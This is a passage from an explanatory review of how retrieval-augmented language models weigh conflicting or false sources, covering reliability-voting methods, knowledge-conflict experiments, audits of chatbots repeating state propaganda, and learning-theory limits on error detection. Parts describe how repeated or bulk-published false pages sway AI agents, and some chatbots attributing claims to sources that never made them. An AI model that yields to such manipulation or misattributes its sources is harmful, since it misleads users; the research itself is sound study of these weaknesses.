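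Hwang and colleagues built this loop into a RAG system, adapting a version that Li and Yu had developed for combining the judgements of paid online workers. For each question, their system retrieves passages from one source at a time and has the language model answer from those passages alone. A second program checks each answer against the passages and replaces it with "I don't know" if they don't support it. The system then groups answers that mean the same thing and takes a weighted vote.

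When the passages were irrelevant, a small Llama model without the support check still answered correctly 26% of the time, evidently from its weights. Without the check, an unreliable source can therefore get credit for answers it didn't supply. In a test with four unreliable sources that rarely had anything relevant, leaving out the check lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 49.0%.

For the main tests, the researchers used 200 questions to estimate reliability and another 1,400 to measure accuracy. In the harshest version there were nine sources, some of them right 90% of the time and the rest only 10%, and each covered 60% of the questions. These are the results on Natural Questions, the set of real search queries that Lewis and colleagues also used:

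| Unreliable sources, out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Majority vote | Estimated reliability | True reliability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

With seven unreliable sources, the estimated weights did as well as the true ones. In another test, one reliable source dated the return of a television series to November 2017, and two unreliable ones dated it to November 2018. The weighted vote gave the correct year, 2017, but a majority vote did not.

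Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on real people, using statements by two politicians that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, and posts by an account that shares breaking news. Their system checked each claim against the top 20 results from Google News. It estimated the politicians' reliability at 0.175 and 0.539, where the fact-checkers' verdicts gave 0.165 and 0.606. For the news account, the estimate was 0.660 and the true figure 0.738. These estimates are good, but a news search for a politician's well-known claim may well return articles about the fact-checkers' verdicts. In that case, the system would still be relying on the fact-checkers' labels. The researchers expect trouble with specialised topics, where there is little to check a claim against.

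### Copies, shared errors and coordinated falsehoods

Nine sources can yield the correct answer even when seven of them are usually wrong, because the wrong sources rarely agree with each other. The benchmark has nine wrong answers for each question, and a source that is wrong gives one of them at random. With seven unreliable sources, the correct answer gets 1.5 votes on average, while any particular wrong answer gets only about 0.43.

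If the seven sources had agreed on one falsehood per question, it would have received about 3.8 votes on average. The falsehood would usually have won the first vote, the seven would have scored well for matching it, and the loop would have given them even more weight. Hwang and colleagues generated every source independently, so their results don't show how well the method works when sources copy each other or coordinate.

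The library example involves copying. Suppose the blogger took all ten opening dates from the travel guide, and the archive has the same dates for six buildings and different dates for four. The guide and the blog outvote the archive two to one on those four, so they each score ten out of ten and the archive scores six, even if all ten of its dates are correct. Every further round gives the same scores.

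Copying misleads most when independent mistakes would be spread over many wrong answers. In the odds above, 1913 was the only possible wrong year. If a mistaken source were equally likely to give any of nine wrong years, two independent sources would be unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Even with the archive at 0.9 and the others at 0.6, the odds would then be 9 to 4 for 1913. If the blog copied the guide, they go back to 6 to 1 for 1931. The best answer then depends entirely on whether the blogger did any research, which the blogger may well not mention.

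Some methods can detect when one source has copied another. Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava showed in 2009 that shared mistakes are the best clue, because two accurate sources will agree anyway, whereas two sources with the same odd errors probably didn't arrive at them separately. But to spot a shared mistake, a system needs some idea of the truth, which requires other sources that are independent and mostly right, and the library question has only one other source.

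Sources can also share an error without copying from each other. Perhaps the guide's writer and the blogger both visited the library and read the same misprinted leaflet. Coordinated falsehoods are worse, because the people spreading them can publish as many pages as they like. In a simulation in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), AI agents accepted a fabricated claim 88.1% of the time when one of their ten search results was fabricated. When five or more were fabricated, they accepted it at least 98% of the time.

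However much data there is, agreement alone cannot distinguish a world where most sources are right from one where most are wrong in the same way. When each question has two possible answers, swapping every true answer for the false one and replacing each source's reliability r with 1 − r leaves the probability of the pattern of agreement unchanged. In the library's case, three independent sources with reliability 0.6 give odds of 2 to 3, and three with reliability 0.4 give 3 to 2. The loop chooses between these worlds by starting with a majority vote, which amounts to assuming that sources are right more often than not. That is a fair assumption for encyclopaedias and newspapers, but it comes from outside the passages.

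The objection is partly right. A system can learn how reliable sources are without labelled answers and without relying on the model's training, provided it has many questions that several sources answer, the sources are mostly independent, and they don't tend to make the same errors. An ordinary RAG prompt has one question and a handful of passages, which is far too little data for this.

### Whether training documents can teach a model which source to trust

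If the model must judge for itself how reliable the passages are, it has to learn how. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on documents can teach this. They asked whether a model that has seen one source turn out right and another turn out wrong will then learn more from new documents by the source that was right.

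The experiments mainly used Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, and 4,000 famous people. Each person got a random string as an alias. Some training documents were "definitions" that linked an alias to a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". In this example, "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag, another random string that stands for the definition's source. Because the tags were meaningless, the model could not have learned anything about them beforehand.

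The first stage of training used definitions of aliases, each with one of two tags, and questions and answers about those aliases, all as separate documents. The answers fitted the person named in a definition if it had the reliable tag, but never if it had the unreliable tag. For example, a definition with the reliable tag might identify "xyz" as Cleopatra, and the answer to "What did xyz do?" would be "Queen". A definition with the unreliable tag might identify "abc" as Socrates, while the answers placed "abc" in the United Kingdom.

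The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases for new people, with no questions or answers. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. Its answers matched the definitions more often when the definitions had the reliable tag. All the new definitions were accurate for the purposes of this test, so the model learned less from accurate statements with the other tag because of that tag's record. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, and the model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well.

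The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. It grew as the tags became better predictors of whether a definition fitted the answers, and it disappeared when they predicted nothing. When the tags predicted this almost perfectly, the model learned more from definitions that had the reliable tag but contradicted the answers than from definitions that had the unreliable tag but fitted them. The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. It appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition.

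Krasheninnikov and colleagues have a partial explanation, based on the gradients that set the direction of each training step. After the first stage, the gradient for a definition aligned more closely with the gradients for the matching questions and answers when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one. With the reliable tag, a step that taught the model "xyz is Cleopatra" would therefore also push it towards answering "Queen". The researchers don't know what produces this alignment. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the same result at a higher level, as the model inferring which source is reliable because that would explain the rest of its training data.

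When the researchers also asked directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the two familiar tags was wider. But the model did best on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen before the second stage, even though the reliable tag had a perfect record. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why. When they trained on the data from both stages together, the model again did best on definitions with the reliable tag. The first stage may have mostly taught the model to discount the unreliable source, and taught it little about trusting the reliable one.

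Nobody marked the definitions true or false, but the questions and answers served as labels. The model could compare the definitions with the answers, which training treated as correct. If the answers had been wrong, the model would have learned to favour whichever tag marked the definitions that agreed with them. The researchers note that conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could make a bad source seem reliable in the same way.

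The result has other limitations. The data were artificial, and in a later experiment with more natural documents, Slocum and colleagues found that changing the credibility of the people and institutions cited made little difference to how well a model absorbed a false claim. Also, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the definitions in the prompt instead of the training data, the model used them, but the effect of the tags did not appear.

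### Web addresses in pretraining

Developers usually leave out where each document came from during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict raw text. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) suggest that this is one reason models handle sources poorly, since a model can then learn the differences between sources only from clues such as style. An obvious remedy is to include each document's web address in the training text.

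In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way matched the average score on ten tests of a standard model trained on 50% more text. Adding a web address to the prompt also changed the finished model's accuracy. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts.

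Another experiment counts against the idea that the training gains come from the model learning which sites are accurate. Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, using one string per site, and the average score was exactly as good as with the real addresses. The gains therefore required only a label showing which documents belonged together. They leave open whether the model learns to give more weight to useful sources or just organises the text better, without distinguishing sources by quality.

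*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that adding documents' URLs sped up pretraining, while adding scores for their educational quality made no noticeable difference. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that adding information about documents can also do harm. On some tasks, it made models worse at working out from a short prompt what kind of text they were dealing with.

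A web address helps a model distinguish a message board from an encyclopaedia, so that it can write like either. Someone still has to decide which one the model should resemble when it answers a question. Gao and colleagues made that decision in their experiment when they picked the trivia site.

### What current models bring to a conflict

Trained models already favour some kinds of sources over others. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables that disagreed about a single fact, such as an invented person's date of birth. The sources named for the tables were also invented, so the models could not have memorised anything about them or the facts. Eleven of the 13 favoured both government agencies and newspapers over both named individuals and social media accounts. The passages contained no instruction to do this, so the ranking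 must have come from training.

Ranking sources by reputation is only a rough guide to which claim is correct. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A model that always ranks newspapers above individuals would get that comparison wrong.

The ranking was also easy to disrupt. When the researchers showed a social media account's table twice under the same account name, all the models shifted towards that account and away from the government agency, even though the second copy added no evidence. When the table appeared once under the names of two different accounts, the models stayed with the government agency. They reacted far more to repeated text than to an additional source, which is a problem in the library example, where the blog repeats the travel guide.

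A model can recognise the more reliable source and still not give its answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman gave models two contradictory documents about an invented subject, each with a web address, and told them to disregard untrustworthy sources. When the sources were *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a fan-fiction site, Llama 3.3 70B failed to give the encyclopaedia's answer 33% of the time, GPT-4o 24%, and o3, which reasons at length before answering, 2.8%. All the models could name the better source when asked separately. Prompting a model to judge its sources before answering may not help much, however. *ConflictScore* (2026) tested this with a smaller reasoning model on TruthfulQA, and the score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

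A model may side with the better source only because it tends to accept the claims it is shown. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) lists choosing between conflicting sources as an open research question and proposes a stricter test. The test would ask a model the same question with a true update, with a plausible false update, and with too little evidence, varying the date and origin of the passages while keeping the candidate answers fixed. A good model would change its answer only when the evidence warranted it.

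### How far the argument holds

The final step of the argument is too narrow, because training is only one source of the outside information needed to choose between conflicting passages. That information can also come from weights a developer sets by hand, or from comparing the sources across many other questions. In the library example, a strong reasoning model might well choose 1931 if the context shows that passage A comes from a council archive. It would be relying on the usually sound general assumption that archives are reliable, which would mislead it if this archive's records were carelessly kept.

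Grounding does not improve the model's idea of which source to trust. Suppose the model chooses 1913 and a librarian writes in to correct it. The system can store the letter and retrieve it the next time someone asks about Harrow Street. But the model's weights have not changed, so when the archive and the travel guide disagree about the town hall, it will choose between them the same way it did the first time.

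## What models do when retrieved passages are false or disagree

The model had no record of the Harrow Street library, so it could rely only on the passages. For better-known subjects, its weights often already encode an answer, and either that answer or a false passage could determine its response. Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" when a passage contradicts either the model's weights or another passage.

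### A false passage against the model's memory

Two early experiments seemed to give opposite results. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model could answer correctly from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another of the same kind. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

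The main model tested was T5, a text-generating model trained to answer questions from passages. T5 went back to its original answer up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions, and up to 75% of the time after training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. Larger versions relied on memory more than smaller ones.

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that models changed their answers much more readily. They asked each model a question without documents, recorded its answer, and then had ChatGPT write fluent passages supporting a different one. When the context contained two such passages and none supporting the original answer, ChatGPT kept that answer in only 3.7% of cases, GPT-4 in 8.9% and Google's PaLM2 in 15.8%, not counting replies of "uncertain".

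Part of the gap comes from the kind of passage used. Swapping a single name leaves clues that the passage is false. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." when given a sentence that called London the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. When Xie and colleagues gave the same models passages with swapped names and fluent false passages, the models often didn't follow the swapped ones but mostly followed the fluent ones.

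Training probably also explains much of T5's tendency to keep old answers. T5 chose the old answer over the new one 29.5% of the time on questions it was trained on, but only 1.5% of the time on test questions whose answers never appeared in training.

Trusting memory over a retrieved passage isn't always right, either. ChatGPT gave about as many wrong answers as right ones when it answered Xie and colleagues' questions about people, places and works without documents. For example, it named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the conflicting passage gave the right one.

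### Three kinds of conflict

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that researchers have been comparing three different situations. In the first, a model sees one document and nothing prompts it to recall its own answer, and the quality of the document matters most. In the second, the model has just stated its own answer or another passage supports that answer, and the outcome depends on how well the model knows the fact. In the third, the instructions determine which source to use. On this account, both older results about a lone false document belong to the first situation, and they differ because fluent passages are more convincing than altered ones.

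According to Jeripity Venkata's summary of the two older papers, models answered from memory 47% of the time in one and followed the document 96% of the time in the other. The original results vary more. The 96% matches ChatGPT's result with two conflicting passages, but PaLM2 followed them only 84% of the time. The text of Longpre and colleagues' paper gives maximums of 20% and 75% for their two training sets, and no overall figure of 47%.

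The new experiment used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each came with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | False sentence, then question | Model answers first, then sees the sentence | Model told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
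| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The last column comes from 100 of the questions. DeepSeek's 53.4% is low partly because the model gave neither answer about a quarter of the time.

After committing to an answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer more often when the subject was obscure. It switched on 94.6% of questions about the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia and on 71.0% of those about the most-viewed. Gemini switched at nearly the same rate for both groups.

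The models look gullible in the first column because they treated the prompt, a sentence followed by a question about it, as a reading exercise. They could still give their own answers, and when the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini mostly ignored the same sentences. Jin, Yang and Chen's two instructions exploit the same ambiguity about whether to answer from the document or from the model's own knowledge.

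That warning is not much use as a general remedy, because a model that ignores its documents will ignore the accurate ones too.

### How much the wording matters

Jeripity Venkata did not vary the quality of the documents, so the claim that fluency matters rests on the older work. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give it some direct support. They tested 31 models with up to 32 billion weights, using prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London" followed by a question about Poland's capital. When they replaced the single sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating the false claim, every model gave the false answer more often, by a median of 19 percentage points.

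Fluency may not be the whole reason. The researchers also kept the single false sentence and inserted a paragraph about plant cells, which gives no evidence about Poland, before the question. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights then gave the false capital 93% of the time, up from 29%. In some Qwen and Ministral models, the same paragraph lowered the rate by as much as 28 and 39 points.

The wording of the question had an even larger effect. Replacing the question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate at which Qwen3-14B relied on memory by up to 95 percentage points, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80 points for changes of wording. A single percentage for how often a model relies on its context therefore reflects the prompt at least as much as the model.

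Larger models relied more on memory overall, partly because the smallest had memorized so little. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, even when they were not shown a false sentence. Models also tended to stick with memorized facts about frequently mentioned countries, but this pattern was clear in only 17 of the 31 models and disappeared in the two largest Qwen models.

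Fouilhé and colleagues also compared some models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions or to reason. Post-training reduced the Qwen models' reliance on memory by 12.7 points on average, but increased it by 20.9 points in the Ministral models trained to follow instructions. Post-training therefore doesn't always make a model harder to mislead. The effect presumably depends on which answers the developers rewarded.

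### Passages that contradict each other

Retrieval usually returns several passages, and some may agree with what the model learned in training. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 kept its own answer 65.4% of the time when one passage supported it and one contradicted it, and 50.3% of the time when one supported it and two contradicted it. ChatGPT kept its answer less often, 43.0% and 30.0% of the time in the same two cases.

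The order of the passages also mattered for most models. A small Llama 2 model kept its answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 83% when it came second. ChatGPT slightly favoured whichever passage came first. These models are three years old, so the exact numbers are now mostly of historical interest.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, used real web pages rather than invented passages. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find pages arguing each side. The tests of one model, Llama 2, used 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

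The model received one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and had to choose. The researchers repeated this with many pairs, in both orders, and computed each paragraph's win rate:

win rate = times the model gave this paragraph's answer / times the paragraph appeared in a pair.

They then edited the paragraphs to see what changed the win rate. As a baseline, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end, which should make no difference. Changes that would impress many human readers, such as adding scientific references or a more confident tone, did about as well as the baseline or worse. But the win rate rose substantially when they added a line at the top that repeated the question and said the text was about it.

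Relevance may therefore help a passage twice, first in reaching the context and again when the model chooses between conflicting passages. If the travel guide's page had the heading "When did the Harrow Street library open?", the model might favour it over a page of council records that gives the date in passing, although the heading is no evidence that the library opened in 1913.

Wan and colleagues left out the pages' addresses and publication dates and told the models to use only the text. The models had no direct way to tell a health agency's page from a blog, so the experiment shows which wording sways them but shows little about how they treat a named source. Studies by Ahdritz and Kleiman and by Schuster and colleagues did name the sources, and most models favoured the more reputable ones, though not reliably. Wan and colleagues' questions also had no agreed answers, so a high win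 rate is not in itself evidence of a mistake.

Wan and colleagues also showed models one paragraph at a time and asked them to rate how convincing it was from 1 to 5. The ratings had little to do with which paragraphs the models' answers agreed with when paragraphs conflicted. This matters for anyone who wants a model to vet its own sources.

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) is the closest later work that uses real search results. It takes questions from several existing collections, including Wan and colleagues', and retrieves the top ten Google results for each question. Human annotators read the pages and label the type of conflict, if there is one. Two pages may disagree because one is out of date or because they express different opinions. They may also only seem to disagree because each gives part of the answer.

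Each type of conflict calls for a different response. A model should usually prefer the newer page in the first case, report both views in the second and combine the pages in the third. None of these responses fits the library, where two pages give different years for the same event and at least one is wrong. The short extracts that Google displays under its links often left out the context needed to resolve a conflict, so a system that reads only those extracts is at a disadvantage.

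### Confident answers from the wrong evidence

A popular way to detect a doubtful answer is to ask the model the same question several times, because its answers will probably vary if it is guessing. In a RAG system, though, every attempt may start from the same bad evidence, so the answers can agree and still be wrong.

*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) describes a system that was asked which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I. The system retrieved material about Ramesses II, whose temple is next to it, and answered "Ramesses II" all five times.

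As in the original RAG system, the probability of an answer is a sum over the passages that retrieval might return. If retrieval returns the same passages almost every time, one term makes up nearly all of the sum. Asking the question again may then produce a different answer, but it will rarely be based on different passages.

Julka asked each question in six test collections five times. With ordinary vector-based retrieval, all five answers agreed for 59% of the wrong answers. The figure was 42% with a system that retrieves from a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them. These figures are upper limits on how often faulty retrieval caused the error, because a model can also repeat a mistake stored in its weights or give a good answer that the test marks wrong.

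Julka proposes checking separately whether the repeated answers agree, whether the retrieved passages support them, and whether the graph supports them. Answers that passed all three checks were correct 91.9% of the time, compared with 69.7% for all answers, but only 7.7% passed. Out of 1,000 answers, the rule would accept 77, of which about 71 would be correct, and withhold more than 600 other correct ones. That might suit a hospital, where someone can look up the rest, but it would work poorly for a search engine.

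These checks catch answers that don't match their evidence. In the Egyptian example, the retrieved passages contradicted the answer, and only the check for contradictions flagged it. Suppose instead that retrieval returns the travel guide and the blog every time someone asks about the library. The model would answer 1913 five times, both passages would support it, and the evidence would concern the right building, so all the checks could pass.

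Commercial chatbots make similar mistakes. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit in which Stanford researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news in February 2026. The best ones answered about 95% correctly. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% occurred because the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and another 32.7% because it used a source on the same theme with different facts. When the chatbots found a correct source, they almost always took the right answer from it.

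For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. One chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10–12%, and answered 10%. The audit marks this as an error because its answer key is the BBC article. Readers still don't know which figure is correct or why the two differ.

### The NPR and NewsGuard test

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test of how often ordinary chatbots repeat falsehoods that people are really spreading, which experiments with invented passages don't measure. NPR, the American broadcaster, ran the test with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories. They chose 15 false stories that China, Iran or Russia, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question and one that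 assumed the story was true.

In June 2026, for instance, Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. One test question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. All six pointed out that the monastery question had a false premise.

An answer counted as a debunk if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the 180 answers met all three conditions. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12 failed to challenge the story at all, which leaves roughly 30 that were muddled.

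Some muddled answers could easily mislead a reader. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it, and the claim came from a video imitating *Le Point*. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

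Search engines did worse than chatbots by NPR's measure. Abu-Fadel reports failures on 18 of 120 result pages, or 15%, against just under 7% of chatbot answers. The two rates do not measure quite the same thing, because a result page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. One accurate link was enough to pass, whether or not a user would have clicked it. That rule favours the search engines, so the chatbots' lead is more impressive.

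The 62 AI summaries that appeared above search results failed more often than the links below them, though they still debunked most of the stories. Google's AI Overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually debunked the story, while Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and usually failed to. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links.

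Propaganda about a major war is in some ways an easy test, because many people work to expose it. The Stanford researchers tested smaller falsehoods by changing one detail in a question about the news, such as who had said something. Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions. Grok 4 scored 70% on the altered questions, and GPT-5 scored 19%.

Noticing a false detail did not guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 pointed out 59% but had the highest accuracy because its searches often found the true facts anyway.

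### Earlier audits of false claims

Chatbots did worse in NewsGuard's own audits than in its test with NPR. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of responses, up from 18% a year earlier. According to The Decoder, their refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero as they gained web search.

The chatbots therefore debunked more claims and also repeated more. Debunks, which make up the remainder, rose from about 51% to 65% of responses. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false responses rose from 26% to 35%. Nearly half of the apparent doubling in false responses would have happened even if the chatbots had started answering the questions they used to decline but kept the same error rate.

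By January 2026, the rate was a little over 28% across 11 products, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NPR's 7%, from six months later, is not directly comparable because it leaves out muddled answers. The audits also cover more products, including two that NPR did not test and that did especially badly in 2025, Inflection's (57%) and Perplexity (47%). The 2025 audit also used some prompts designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards (TechBriefly, 2025), whereas NPR asked only neutral and leading questions.

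Timing may matter as much. NewsGuard explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it tests claims in the month they are spreading, and that chatbots start citing debunks as they appear. Some stories in the NPR test had been circulating for seven months, which gave journalists plenty of time to correct them.

### Whether the cited pages support the answer

A chatbot can reject a false story and still cite pages that don't support what it says. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, splits each overview into individual claims and checks them against the full text of every page the overview cites. The cited pages did not support 11.03% of the claims: no cited page mentioned 6.98%, a cited page contradicted 2.66%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.39%.

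Some of the 11% is an artefact of the method. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, largely because people had asked about the weather and Google took the temperatures from a data feed rather than the text of the cited pages. The study also measures whether the cited pages support a claim, not whether it is true, so a claim that none of them mentions may well be true. The 2.66% is more worrying because a reader who followed the links would find a source that contradicts the claim.

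Medical answers did much worse in another study. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covers 3,474 overviews on medical questions and uses a program to judge whether the text cited for a statement supports it. The program found support for 47.1% of the statements it could check. Because it was stricter than human judges, the estimate was corrected to 56.7%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%.

The subject matter explains at most part of the difference. The medical study required support from the page cited for each statement, while the Washington University researchers accepted support from any page the overview cited. A summary that attaches the right facts to the wrong links would do badly on the first test and well on the second.

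### What made the chatbots reject false stories

The NPR results show that chatbots do not accept everything they read. The chatbots had web access and the false stories were on the web, but most of their answers still debunked those stories. The reason for this is much less clear.

A model's weights may have held enough information to cast doubt on the story. Any recent model's training data covers Russia's years of shelling Ukrainian cities, which makes a story about Ukraine bombing its own monastery suspicious even if the data includes no report of the attack. The training data may also include some corrections.

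Published fact-checks probably helped models reject false claims. Abu-Fadel reports research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had addressed. The gap may partly reflect which stories fact-checkers choose, but fact-checks also helped in an experiment described in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Researchers gave models summaries of PolitiFact's fact-checks alongside the claims to be judged, and accuracy improved greatly. Ordinary web search gave smaller and less consistent gains.

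Unlike most retrieved passages, a fact-check labels a particular claim as false after somebody has investigated it. A chatbot that retrieves one only has to assess whether to trust the fact-checker, not which of two sources about the monastery is more reliable. No such label is available for the Harrow Street library, because nobody has published a fact-check about it.

Search ranking may also help by placing accurate reports above propaganda in the results the model sees. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded. Wack's research also found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Anyone who publishes false pages in bulk can help create that condition. Neither result shows whether the bad sources caused the bad answers or whether both were common on subjects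 that reliable outlets had ignored.

Finally, the companies may have trained their models to flag doubtful premises and sources. One ChatGPT answer included a warning that the signature count for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media, and labelled examples could encourage such warnings. But NPR tested finished products, each with its own weights, search engine and instructions. To measure the effect of labelled training, researchers would need to compare two versions of one model that differed only in that training and were given the same passages.

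## Why correct examples alone do not teach a model to recognise errors

Some accurate text, such as a fact-check, identifies a particular claim as false, but most only states what is true. An encyclopaedia, for example, gives the year a library opened without listing the years when it did not. People who know a subject well can usually spot a false statement about it, but learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from examples, gives a reason to doubt that a model could learn to do the same from accurate documents alone, even with an unlimited supply. Correct examples show what is true, but they often leave open whether something that hasn't appeared is false.

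### Learning a set from its members

In 1967, E. Mark Gold described learning as a game, partly to understand how children learn a language from the sentences they hear. Someone secretly picks a set from a list of candidates that the learner knows. The learner sees members of the set one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, and guesses a candidate after each one. Every member must eventually appear. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it always guesses the right set, even if it never knows that it has reached that point. Gold called this identification in the limit.

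Johnson (2004) points out in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* that no single set is hard to learn in this sense, because a learner could name that set every time. The difficulty comes from how the candidate sets relate to one another. If each candidate consists of all the multiples of some number, for example, the learner can guess the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. If the correct set is the multiples of 6, the number 6 must appear eventually, and every guess after that is right.

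Suppose the candidate sets are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on. This is easy, because the learner can guess all the numbers up to the largest one seen so far. But adding one more candidate, the set of all whole numbers, makes the task impossible. A learner that has seen 1 to 50 can't tell whether 51 is missing because it doesn't belong or because it hasn't come up yet. If the learner guesses "all whole numbers" and the truth is {1, …, 50}, no later example will contradict the guess. Johnson's version of Gold's theorem covers every collection that contains an endless chain of growing sets and the set that combines them all.

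In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact condition for learning from correct examples alone. Every candidate must have a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members that no smaller candidate inside it also contains in full. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can name that candidate without risk of guessing too large a set. For the multiples of 6, the number 6 is enough, because any candidate that contains 6 contains all its multiples. The set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale in the collection above, because any finite group of numbers has a largest member n, and the smaller candidate {1, …, n} contains the whole group.

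*Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes a quick test. If each item belongs to only finitely many candidates, learning from correct examples alone is guaranteed to succeed. The sets of multiples pass, since 12, for example, is a multiple of only six numbers. But many natural collections fail Angluin's condition, including the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a very simple kind of machine can recognise.

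Gold also considered a learner that eventually sees every item, labelled as inside or outside the set. This learner can succeed with any countable collection of candidate sets, meaning one that can be arranged in a numbered list, even an endless one. It names the first candidate on the list that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the right one misclassifies some item, and the learner rules that candidate out when it sees the item's label. With correct examples only, this method can get stuck on a candidate that contains the whole correct set plus other items, because every example fits it.

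### Detecting errors is as hard as identifying the truth

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to language models in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Each candidate set represents a possible world and contains all the statements that are true in it. The model under test is represented by the set of all statements it can output, and it errs if any of them is outside the set of true statements.

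A detector receives true statements one at a time. It can check whether the model outputs a given statement and whether that statement is true in a given candidate world, but it is not told which candidate world is real. After each example, it outputs a verdict on the model, either "errs" or "no error". It succeeds if its verdicts are eventually right and stay right, whichever candidate world is real, whatever the model outputs and whatever order the examples come in.

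Karbasi and colleagues prove that an error detector can be learned from true examples alone if and only if the collection of possible worlds is identifiable in Gold's sense, a condition they think is rarely met. They also prove that a detector can be learned for every countable collection if the examples include both true and false statements, labelled as such.

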